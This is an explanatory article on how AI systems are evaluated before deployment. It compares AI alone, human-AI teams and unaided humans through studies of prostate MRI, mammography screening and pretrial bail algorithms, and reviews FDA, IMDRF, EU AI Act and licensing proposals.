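# Whether to Compare AI Alone or Human-AI Teams with Unaided Humans

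## Comparing AI with human performance before it is allowed into use

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems read medical scans, suggest diagnoses and drive cars, and their mistakes can injure people. Before such a system goes into use, a regulator or hospital has to decide how well it must perform. A common requirement is that it perform at least as well as the people who do the work now. This test is appealing because nobody has to agree in the abstract on a tolerable number of missed tumours or road deaths, since the public already lives with the number that human radiologists and drivers produce. For cars, the test is called "positive risk balance". Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving held in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human drivers cause. In June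 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which require the systems to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

When a machine does the whole job, there are only two performances to compare. In medicine, a doctor usually sees the AI's output and then makes the decision, so there are three: the human alone, the AI alone (its output scored as if it were the final decision), and the human and AI as a team. "At least as well as humans" could refer to the AI alone or to the team, and a large study of prostate scans shows how much the choice can matter.

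### The prostate MRI study

Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, asked 61 readers from 17 countries to look for prostate cancer in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, with and without help from an AI system. Most of the readers practised routinely and 18 were still in residency. The scans came from 360 men with a suspicious blood test or physical examination, of whom 122 had "clinically significant" cancer, which excludes the lowest-grade tumours. The AI combined the five best algorithms from an international competition. For each scan, it overlaid a map of suspicious spots on the image and gave the patient an overall score from 1 to 10.

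The study had a crossover design, in which every reader worked both with and without the AI. Each reader received 60 of the 360 examinations and, in the first session, judged half of them with the AI and half without. After a four-week gap, which gave readers time to forget the scans, each reader judged all 60 again in a new order, with the conditions swapped. This produced 3,660 readings with the AI and 3,660 without. Because the same radiologists worked under both conditions, a better result with the AI cannot be due to better radiologists having been assigned to use it.

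Scoring the answers requires a standard that does not depend on the readers. For most of the men, it was tissue from a biopsy or, in 48 cases, from the surgically removed prostate. Another 61 men had no biopsy, and at least three years of follow-up without significant cancer counted as proof that they did not have it. This is a good standard, but Twilt and colleagues acknowledge one weakness, which is that the decision to take a biopsy was based on the original radiologist's reading of the scan. If that radiologist overlooked a cancer and it stayed undetected through follow-up, any human or AI reader that pointed to it would be marked wrong.

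### Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

Radiologists grade prostate scans on a five-point scale of suspicion called PI-RADS, and a score of 3 or more usually counts as positive. With the AI, sensitivity at this threshold, the share of significant cancers that readers caught, rose from 94.3% to 96.8%, or from about 115 of the 122 cancers to about 118. Specificity, the share of men without significant cancer whom readers correctly cleared, rose from 46.7% to 50.1%, so about half of these men still had a positive reading. Twilt and colleagues report a net effect of three more cancers found and ten fewer false alarms.

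Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much without the other, since a reader who calls every scan positive has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. In another prostate study, *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI in prostate cancer*, the AI raised average specificity from 59.7% to 67.8% while sensitivity fell from 90.2% to 84.5%. Overall accuracy, the share of all scans judged correctly, rose slightly. But among 127 men, 53 of them with significant cancer, the average reader missed about eight cancers with AI instead of five, and raised about six fewer false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy, which overall accuracy does not reflect because it counts both errors equally.

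Sensitivity and specificity also shift with the threshold. Two readers may be equally good at telling who has cancer but differ in how much suspicion they need before they call a case positive. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) removes this dependence, because the curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen man with cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen man without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The readers in the Twilt study also gave each patient a suspicion score from 0 to 100 so that the AUROC could be calculated.

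| Who judges the scan | AUROC (95% confidence interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.882 (0.854–0.910) | 94.3% | 46.7% |
| Team | 0.916 (0.893–0.938) | 96.8% | 50.1% |
| AI alone | 0.947 (0.927–0.968) | AUROC only | AUROC only |

Unaided readers ranked about 12 in every 100 such pairs of men in the wrong order, readers with the AI about 8, and the AI alone about 5.

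A manufacturer could truthfully report from this table that the AI helps radiologists, since they scored 0.916 with it and 0.882 without it, or that the AI beats radiologists, since it scored 0.947 alone. A critic could report that radiologists hold the AI back, since they ranked patients less well with its answer in front of them than it did by itself. Assistance closed only about half of the gap between the unaided readers and the AI. Both the AI alone and the team pass the test of being at least as good as unaided humans, but the first result seems to support letting the AI work by itself, and the second seems to support giving it to radiologists as an aid. These figures are not enough to determine which comparison should decide acceptance.

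The claim that readers hold the AI back is the least secure of the three. The study formally tested only assisted against unassisted reading. The AI alone was a descriptive benchmark, and its confidence interval slightly overlaps the team's. The benchmark is also only an AUROC, which measures ranking across all thresholds, including some that no clinic would use. It does not show how many cancers the AI would have missed if its score had decided who got a biopsy. The conditions also favoured the AI. Twilt and colleagues chose a system that had already done well on patients from the same cohort, while the readers worked at an unfamiliar online workstation after six practice cases. These limitations don't eliminate the gap, but it might be narrower for radiologists working in their own department with an AI they have used for a year. One study also can't show how common the pattern is. *Artificial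 Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review of mostly retrospective studies, found that AI improved readers' performance more consistently than it matched them on its own.

The result for "the human alone" is also an average, taken over readers with different levels of experience. The 34 readers classed as experts, who had read more than 1,000 prostate scans and read more than 200 a year, gained 0.018 in AUROC from the AI. The other 27 gained 0.053, which put them above the unaided experts on that measure, though their specificity remained below that of the unaided experts. A system can therefore look more or less useful depending on which readers the study recruits.

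### Ways of joining human and AI

The human-AI team in this study also worked in one particular way, with the AI's map and score on the screen while the readers formed their judgement. Radiologists call this concurrent reading. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, distinguishes it from using the AI as a "second reader", where the output appears only after the radiologist has read the scan. Research on decision-making outside radiology similarly distinguishes AI-first from human-first workflows. According to the survey of earlier experiments in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who see the AI's recommendation first decide faster and feel more confident, while people who must give a provisional answer first are less likely to follow the AI when it is wrong. One of those experiments found no significant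 difference in accuracy between the two orders.

*Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) tested the human-first order on prostate scans. Six readers judged scans from 100 patients without AI, then judged each scan again immediately afterwards with the output of a commercial system. Their performance barely changed. The AUROC was 0.86 before and 0.87 after, a difference well within chance, and sensitivity fell from 0.89 to 0.87. The readers changed their PI-RADS score in 35 of 600 readings, about 6%, and these changes were not clearly improvements. Five of the 15 downgrades concerned men who had significant cancer, and only one of the eight upgrades from a score of 2 did.

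In the Twilt study, the score differed between the two conditions in 33% of readings, and in 17% it crossed the line between a negative and a positive scan. Part of the contrast between the two studies may be that AI changes radiologists' judgments when they see its output early but not when they see it late. But radiologists also disagree with themselves when they reread a scan after a month, and nobody in the Twilt study read the same scan twice without AI, so we can't tell how much of the 33% was due to the AI. The two studies also used different AI systems, and the smaller study had only 26 patients with significant cancer. Still, the contrast shows that describing a test as "with AI" is incomplete without saying when the radiologists saw the AI's output.

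Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Ponsiglione and colleagues call their arrangement concurrent, although it is a second-reader design by the thoracic society's definition. In breast screening, "second reader" means something else. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and an AI second reader replaces one of them. The radiologist and the AI assess the mammogram separately, and if they disagree, another radiologist or a consensus meeting usually decides.

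Breast screening is also where researchers have tried the widest range of arrangements. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies covering about a million examinations. In one family of designs the AI sorts the cases and humans read only some of them, or read some more thoroughly than others. A Danish simulation cleared the examinations with low AI scores automatically, recalled the women with the very highest scores automatically, and left the middle to two radiologists. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, used a gentler rule under which no examination went unread:

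- For AI scores from 1 to 7, one radiologist read the mammogram without seeing the AI's marks.
- For scores of 8 and 9, one radiologist read it with the marks visible.
- For a score of 10, two radiologists read it with the marks visible.

MASAI found 6.10 cancers per 1,000 women screened, against 5.07 with ordinary double reading, and recalled 2.15% of women for further tests, against 2.04%. Across all the sorting designs, Sossavi and colleagues estimate that detection stayed level with double reading, recalls fell by 11%, and initial human readings fell by 44% to 70%. These estimates rely heavily on simulation, since only two of the 13 studies were prospective. A simulation typically replays old records in which the radiologists had never seen an AI score. It can count the readings a rule would have saved, but it cannot show how a radiologist reads a scan after learning that the AI has ranked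 it among the most suspicious.

In the last arrangement, the AI acts alone. Four of the 13 studies measured this, but Sossavi and colleagues left those results out of their pooled figures because no screening programme works that way. One of the four, the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, is still useful because it compared several arrangements on the same 55,581 examinations.

| Who reads the mammogram | Cancers found per 1,000 screened | Women recalled |
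|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4.70 | 2.80% |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 4.84 | 3.1% |
| AI alone | 4.43 | 1.55% |

The human baseline here is a pair of radiologists, a harder standard than the single reader in the prostate study. The AI alone found nearly as many cancers as the pair and recalled about half as many women. Adding radiologists to the AI increased both the cancers found and the women recalled, so whether they worsen this AI's results depends on how many extra recalls are acceptable to find one more cancer.

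## The unit of comparison

The unit of comparison is what a regulator or hospital measures against the human baseline when deciding whether to accept a system. It can be the AI alone or a human-AI team. The AI alone, the team and the unaided human can be compared in three pairs, each suited to a different question.

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| AI alone against human alone | Could the AI replace the person? |
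| Team against human alone | Does adding the AI help? |
| Team against AI alone | Does the person add anything? |

A hospital that plans to show an AI's output to its radiologists needs to know whether they do better with it than without it. It can't infer this from the AI beating unaided radiologists. A hospital that is considering letting the AI work unattended needs to compare it with both unaided radiologists and radiologists who use it, because the hospital could also choose the team, which might do better than the AI even if the AI beats unaided radiologists.

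Researchers often measure too little to answer all three questions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of the 88 that dealt with diagnosis, 67 compared clinicians with and without the AI, and only 36 of those also reported how the AI did alone. The other 31 show whether the AI helped clinicians, but not whether clinicians with the AI did better than the AI alone. The review covered only studies of collaboration, so it can't show how often researchers test an AI with no user at all. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, think academic incentives favour such tests because "AI outperforms physicians" is easier to publish than a study of how physicians use the AI.

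### The argument for testing the deployed system

The case for making the team the unit rests on three premises:

1. Acceptance licenses a use. A regulator that clears a program as an aid for radiologists permits people to use it in that way. It does not certify the program for every job.
2. Harm comes from the system in use. A man with prostate cancer suffers if the radiologist's report misses it, whatever score the AI gave him.
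3. The scores of the components do not determine the score of the team.

It follows that wherever a person makes the final decision, the test has to include that person.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Nobody demands a trial of doctors with and without a new thermometer, even though doctors make the decisions there too. A more accurate thermometer should lead to better decisions, because doctors know what a temperature is and have a settled way of using it. We can't assume the same of more accurate advice from an AI. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, a doctor working alone gets 80 right, and they never err on the same case. They disagree on 30 cases. If the doctor sees the AI's answers and always sides with whichever of them is right, the doctor will score 100. A doctor who always picks the wrong side will score 70, even though the AI's score and the doctor's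 unaided score are the same in both scenarios.

In *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) make the argument for medical devices, using an example from a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussion paper. Software monitors a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and alerts a physician when the patient is about to become unstable. An update gives the alert 15 minutes earlier with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, so it is at least as good by every standalone measure. But a physician who hurries to the bedside and finds a patient who looks well may begin to discount the alerts, in which case the earlier warning does harm. Gerke and colleagues also point to computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. US public health insurance provided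 financial incentives for its use in the early 2000s, but a later study found that physicians did no better with it and in some ways did worse.

This conclusion applies only where a person makes the decision, and it leaves open whether a person should. The AI's own score can still be useful, as discussed in the objections below. The conclusion also concerns what a good test would measure, which may differ from what the law requires.

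### When nobody lets the AI decide

Researchers could score the AI alone on prostate scans without giving it any authority, because tissue or years of follow-up showed who had cancer. In other jobs, the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. If a judge detains someone, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The AI-alone arm is then hypothetical in two ways, since the law or caution usually rules out letting an algorithm decide, and the outcomes of many of its decisions would have to be guessed.

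*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how much one can still learn. Its data come from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides shortly after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature or require cash bail. Some people pay cash bail and go free, so it is not the same as detention. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), is far simpler than an AI that reads scans. It uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local policy to recommend signature release or cash bail.

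For two and a half years, until December 2019, a random half of eligible defendants had a PSA at their first hearing, according to a county memo, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The design assumes that the PSA could affect defendants only through the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if, for example, a judge told a defendant about the score. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests.

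| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both for release | 510 | 543 |
| Both for cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA for bail, judge released | 195 | 162 |
| PSA for release, judge set bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

Judges who had not seen the PSA's recommendation went against it in 30.1% of cases, and judges who had seen it did so in 24.5%. So the PSA had some influence. To find out whether the influence was good, Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A false negative is a release followed by a new arrest. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have been rearrested if released. They then weight the errors:

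*Expected loss = share of false negatives + c × share of false positives*

Here *c* is the weight given to one unnecessary bail relative to one release that ends in a new arrest. When *c* = 1, the loss is the share of wrong decisions.

The court records show the false negatives but never the false positives. Randomisation still makes it possible to compare the team with the human alone. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and some unknown number *N* of them would stay out of trouble if released. Judges without the PSA release 550 of these people and judges with it release 580, which leaves *N* − 550 and *N* − 580 people with unnecessary bail. Random assignment makes *N* the same in both groups apart from chance, so the PSA has prevented 30 unnecessary bails whatever *N* is. In the actual data, the PSA made no significant difference to false negatives, false positives or total errors.

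This method does not work for the PSA alone, since no group of defendants had their bail set by the PSA. But when the judge and the PSA agree, they are right or wrong together, so only their disagreements matter to the comparison. In 195 cases, the PSA recommended bail and an unaided judge released the defendant, so the records show which of them was right. In another 89, the PSA recommended release and the judge set bail, so we don't know whether the defendant would have been rearrested if released. Assuming first that none of the 89 would have been rearrested, and then that all of them would have been, gives bounds on the difference between the PSA and the judge. The second group of defendants narrows these bounds, because judges who saw the PSA released a larger share of the people it recommended for release, so more outcomes are known.

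The bounds showed that the PSA alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judges did, but they did not show a significant difference in false negatives. In the 2025 *PNAS* version, Ben-Michael and colleagues summarise this as worse classification performance if an algorithm replaces the judge, which slightly overstates the overall result for new arrests. On that outcome, the judges do better only if an unnecessary bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a new arrest. At equal weights the overall comparison is ambiguous, although no weight between 0.01 and 100 favoured the PSA. For new violent crime, the judges already did better at a weight of 0.35. The data are also interim, covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method.

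The method needs only a recommendation for each case, so it can also assess an AI that no court has used. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and found that it too would have set unnecessary bail more often than the judges. They tested only one prompt on a model that is now old, so the result is weak evidence about what current models would do.

Another limitation is that the method defines a correct decision only by what would happen after release. It counts bail as correct for someone who would be rearrested with or without it, even though bail would not prevent the rearrest. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers what would happen under both decisions and separates people into four groups: those who would not reoffend either way, those whom bail would stop from reoffending, those who would reoffend either way,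 and those who would reoffend only if given bail. A court can then value each decision differently for each group.

Their data come from another randomised trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where the pattern of disagreement was reversed. In 52.7% of the cases without the PSA, the judge set cash bail although the PSA recommended release, and in only 5.0% did the judge release against its recommendation. The unknown outcomes therefore cover about half of all cases, compared with about a tenth in Dane County, and bounds of the earlier kind would be almost uninformative. Imai and colleagues instead assume that among people with the same file, the judge's decision is unrelated to how they would have behaved if released. This is more believable in Utah than in most courts, because judges there decide from the file without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the files.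 The bounds in Dane County did not need this assumption.

### Objections to testing the team

A team's result depends on the people in it and where they work. Gerke and colleagues therefore argue that a full test of the system would have to examine each hospital's staffing, training and workflow, what its insurers pay for and how local courts assign liability. A regulator might even have to approve the software one hospital at a time. They consider this out of reach for today's regulators. The AI's own output does not depend on who reads it, which might seem a reason to test the AI alone.

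But the result of comparing the AI alone with a human alone also depends on the human. The PSA recommended bail more readily than judges in Dane County and far less readily than judges in Utah, so whether it is "at least as good as a judge" could differ between the two places even if no judge ever saw its recommendations. Part of this reversal may come from the formula that produces the recommendation, which each jurisdiction sets for itself. Testing the AI without a human baseline would avoid the variation, but it would leave open the question that acceptance depends on. The objection does show that a single trial cannot justify use everywhere. Gerke and colleagues suggest partial remedies, such as trials in the settings where the software will be used, compulsory training and monitoring after approval. They compare buying medical AI to hiring a physician, since a hospital can't tell from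 a physician's test results how they will do in an existing team. Current practice falls far short of these remedies. Hekler and Buettner cite a count in which only 22 of 521 FDA-authorised AI devices had evidence from randomised trials.

Users also change. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with this. They split the effect of assistance at a given time into two parts:

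*Total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect*

The immediate effect is what happens when someone first uses the aid. The habituation effect is the difference between a person who has had it all along and one who has just received it. Suppose an aid adds 5 percentage points to doctors' accuracy at first use, and a year of growing complacency takes away 7. The aid now lowers accuracy by 2 points, but a one-day trial would have shown a benefit. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who lose the aid after using it with people who never had it. If the people who lose it do worse, they have become deskilled.

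Adaptation is a particular problem for trials that randomise case by case. In the Dane County trial, a judge deciding without the PSA had often seen it in earlier cases. Decisions by the "human alone" in such a trial may therefore differ from those the same person would have made before the algorithm arrived. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that earlier cases had no such influence. A previous analysis of the Dane County trial found none, but acknowledged that its test may have been too weak to detect it.

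Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising the decision-makers. Some always have the aid and some never do, while others start or stop using it at staggered times. Researchers can then estimate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects separately, but they must recruit more people because only some participants contribute to each estimate. Adaptation can also improve a team's results. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) raises the possibility that some disappointing team results come from the way researchers study teams, since people need feedback on the correct answers to learn when to trust an AI. A short trial can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a team will eventually perform. This is a reason to run longer trials that still include the users, because they will adapt after deployment.

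The third objection is that good readers can hide a weak AI, and the Dane County trial supports it. Judges with the PSA did about as well as judges without it, so the team might well have passed a test that required it only to be no worse than the unaided human. Yet the PSA alone would have set more unnecessary bail. The judges protected defendants by ignoring some of its recommendations, which a more deferential judge might not do. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, add that a team can outperform both of its members while all three perform badly, and that an average gain can hide worse results for some groups of people.

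The best reply is to concede the point and report the AI's own score as well, since that score gives some idea of what will happen if the person stops checking. A regulator can also set a minimum level of performance and require the team to do better than the unaided human, because an aid that doesn't improve performance has no benefit to outweigh its risks. The AI alone is still the wrong unit for acceptance, because a strong AI can produce a weak team.

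### Hard cases

If a doctor approves everything the AI recommends, the team's output and score are identical to the AI's, even though a person formally makes the decision. Testing the team as it works in practice would measure this correctly, but doctors may check the AI's recommendations carefully during a trial and stop once it ends. Doctors can also defer to the AI for reasons other than carelessness. Gerke and colleagues describe a case in which a regulator approves software on the understanding that physicians can overrule it, but the insurer pays only for the treatment the software recommends, so physicians rarely overrule it. A developer whose safety case depends on overrides should have to show how often people override the AI in ordinary use and how often those overrides are right. If overrides are rare, the AI's standalone score predicts performance in ordinary use better than the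 trial's team score does.

The same issue arises with cars that steer and brake by themselves but require the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. The unit is then the car with its supervising driver, and the natural baseline is similar drivers on similar roads without the system. A low crash rate would be good evidence about the pair but poor evidence that the software could drive alone, since it includes the times the driver stepped in. This is also a selective labels problem, because when a driver takes over, nobody learns whether the car would have crashed. Better software could even make the pair less safe if drivers respond to it by looking at their phones.

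Even a driverless car may depend on people. If the operator has remote staff who help when the car is stuck, the system that carries passengers includes those staff, the delay on the connection and the number of cars each person looks after. A test with one helper per car would not justify a service with one helper for fifty cars. By the deployed-system argument, a standard such as the United Nations' "competent human driver" should apply to the whole arrangement. The same holds for medical software that makes its own decisions, such as IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease. Staff have to photograph the eye, and Gerke and colleagues note that the FDA required a training programme on taking good images.

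The human baseline should also come from actual practice. Where two radiologists read every mammogram, an AI that beats a single reader may still be worse than current practice. If radiologists already use an older aid, comparing the new product with unaided readers credits it with any gains the old one already provides. But if the older aid makes readers worse, as computer-aided detection may have done, a new product could beat current practice just by impairing them less. Current practice is the right baseline for deciding whether to switch, but a trial should include unaided readers too, unless someone has shown that the existing aid helps.

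Researchers need to choose those unaided readers carefully. Radiologists who have worked with an aid for years may be out of practice without it, and a trial that takes it away for an afternoon measures their current unaided skill rather than the skill they had before they used it. If that skill has declined, the baseline is too low, and the new AI will look better partly because using the old one made the radiologists worse at reading unaided.

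## What medical and AI regulators ask to have tested

Medical device regulators have agreed since 2021 that developers should test the human-AI team, but their detailed rules vary. In the United States, a developer may have to test readers using the AI, the AI alone, or nothing, depending on the type of software. The European Union will require human oversight of high-risk AI, but the relevant article doesn't require anyone to show that this oversight improves decisions. None of these rules requires comparing the team with the AI alone.

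### The shared principles of device regulators

The FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly wrote ten principles for medical devices that use machine learning. Under principle 7 in the MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), developers of a model with a "human in the loop" should focus on how well the person and the model perform together, not only on how the model performs alone. Under principle 8, test conditions should also reflect use by the team.

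The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, issued a revised version as *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). Principle 7 no longer depends on having a human in the loop. It also lists factors for developers to consider, including users' expertise, the potential for overreliance, the device's level of autonomy, and errors under both normal use and foreseeable misuse. A developer who expects doctors to check the output therefore also has to consider what happens when they don't. The wording on monitoring after release became weaker, though, because the 2025 text omits the 2021 text's mention of performance "as it is used by the human-AI team".

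Neither version sets a baseline. A developer could fully follow principle 7 and report that doctors using the AI were right 85% of the time, without measuring how often they are right unaided. The principles also aren't binding. The forum is now turning them into more detailed advice, and its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) matches each principle to stages in a device's life.

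### Software that marks suspicious spots

The FDA is much more specific about computer-assisted detection, software that marks possible abnormalities on a scan for a clinician to look at. Manufacturers usually bring these products to market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the first baseline is the predicate, a device already on sale. They must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

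FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) separates two kinds of test. A standalone test compares the software's marks with the known locations of abnormalities, with no clinician involved. A clinical performance assessment, or reader study, measures how clinicians do when they use the software. The FDA recommends the standalone test in every case. A manufacturer may be able to skip the reader study if it has run the new device and the predicate on the same scans and can show two things:

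- The new device catches more abnormalities or makes fewer false marks, without getting worse on the other measure. A better curve across all thresholds also counts.
- Its marks, right and wrong, fall in roughly the same places as the predicate's.

The second condition exists because two programs with equal scores can mark different things. Suppose two programs each find 90 of 100 lung nodules and make the same number of false marks. One misses ten large nodules that any radiologist would see, and the other misses ten small ones that radiologists also tend to miss. The first program is more useful to a radiologist, even though their standalone scores are equal. The FDA expects the exemption to apply mostly when a company updates its own product. The exemption is a sensible way to avoid repeating an expensive study, but it relies on readers responding to the improved version much as they did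 to the old one.

When a reader study is necessary and the device's marks are visible throughout the reading, the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends the same kind of crossover as in the prostate study by Twilt and colleagues, also with at least four weeks between sessions. For a second-reader device, one session can be enough, as in the study by Ponsiglione and colleagues. The usual control is unaided reading, but a second-reader device can also be compared with a pair of clinicians. Manufacturers may use a set of scans with more disease or harder cases than normal, which keeps the study small but makes its error rates a poor guide to ordinary practice.

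Most of this is advice, but the law requires manufacturers of medical image analyzers to show that their device improves readers' performance. These products include detection aids for mammograms, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay. The law requires augmentation, so a team that only matches unaided readers does not meet the requirement.

The file for such a product may contain both a standalone score and a team score, but these scores don't show whether the reader improves on the AI. The standalone test counts the AI's correct and false marks, while the reader decides whether a patient needs further tests. Somebody would have to turn the marks into a decision for each patient before comparing the two. Software that estimates the probability of disease comes closer to making that decision, but this guidance doesn't cover it. The FDA tells manufacturers of that software to ask the agency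 what evidence they need.

### Advice that doctors can check for themselves

Some clinical software needs no FDA test. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the first excludes software that analyses medical images or signals. None of the radiology systems above can therefore qualify. The second and third limit the exemption to software that works with medical information and supports a health professional's decisions. A program that suggests treatments to a doctor from a patient's records and published guidelines might meet them.

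Under the fourth criterion, the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation itself, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The law treats the doctor as the decision-maker because the doctor can check the software's reasoning. But a busy doctor may accept a recommendation without reading the explanation, and the developer doesn't have to measure how often that happens.

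The FDA revised its interpretation of the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It will now consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it applies the fourth criterion, according to an article in the National Law Review. Both affect whether a doctor has a realistic chance to review the advice. But they are only indirect evidence of whether the doctor does review it, since a doctor with plenty of time can approve recommendations without thinking.

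### IDx-DR and testing without a clinician

A reader study cannot be run if no clinician interprets the result. For example, IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software outputs an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in a year.

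Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial behind the authorisation in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of photographing retinas took the pictures after a short training course. A separate reading centre used wider photographs and a scan that shows the retina's layers to determine who had the eye disease. Among the 819 patients with complete results, the AI had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The researchers had set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance. The confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to 81.8%, so the true figure could be below the target.

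No doctors read the photographs for comparison. The trial tested the AI against fixed targets, so any judgement about how it compares with human doctors had to be made when choosing those targets. Using fixed targets avoids having to decide which doctors should represent "the human alone". It also suits a setting where many patients miss their eye examinations, because the realistic alternative to the AI may be no screening at all. But the trial showed only that IDx-DR was adequately accurate, without testing whether it was at least as good as a human.

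The trial was still closer to a test of the deployed system than the word "standalone" suggests. An AI that scores well on clear archived photographs can fail in a clinic where a beginner takes the pictures. This trial included poor photographs in its analysis, and the system produced a usable result for 96.1% of patients. The trial couldn't show whether patients referred by the AI went on to see a specialist, which also affects their eyesight.

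### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers far more than medicine. Its high-risk category includes AI in regulated products and AI for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

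- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on the output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

All five are things that a person must be able to do, but Article 14 does not itself require proof that the person then makes better decisions. An overseer who overrides the AI's correct answers as often as its wrong ones could satisfy every item on the list. The provision on automation bias is particularly easy to meet, because a developer can make users aware of the bias with a warning and a training session without testing whether either reduces it. Aviation rules go further by requiring manufacturers to evaluate cockpit equipment with pilots.

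Other articles partly address this gap. Article 9 requires developers to manage risks and to test high-risk systems against metrics chosen in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A regulator could reasonably argue that a developer who relies on human oversight to control a risk should test that oversight under Article 9, or that nobody can call oversight effective without evidence. But the Act doesn't explicitly require a comparison of decisions made with and without the overseer.

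These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring. For AI in regulated products, the group in which the Act originally placed medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until then, medical AI in Europe still needs a clinical evaluation under the EU's medical device law.

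### A licence for AI that practises medicine

IDx-DR does one narrow task, so a regulator can set targets for its sensitivity and specificity. No equivalent pair of numbers exists for a language model that takes histories, suggests diagnoses and recommends treatment. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in *JAMA* in spring 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel therefore propose that the US license such systems roughly as it licenses doctors if they make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) had earlier raised the idea of licensing AI, while Congress was considering a bill to let AI prescribe without human approval.

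Bergman described the stages in an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and on any relevant specialist exams. Like a junior doctor in residency, it would then work under supervision in a particular clinic, where clinicians would review its cases. If it performed adequately, a new federal office would license it for a defined set of tasks in that setting. The licence would have to be renewed every one or two years.

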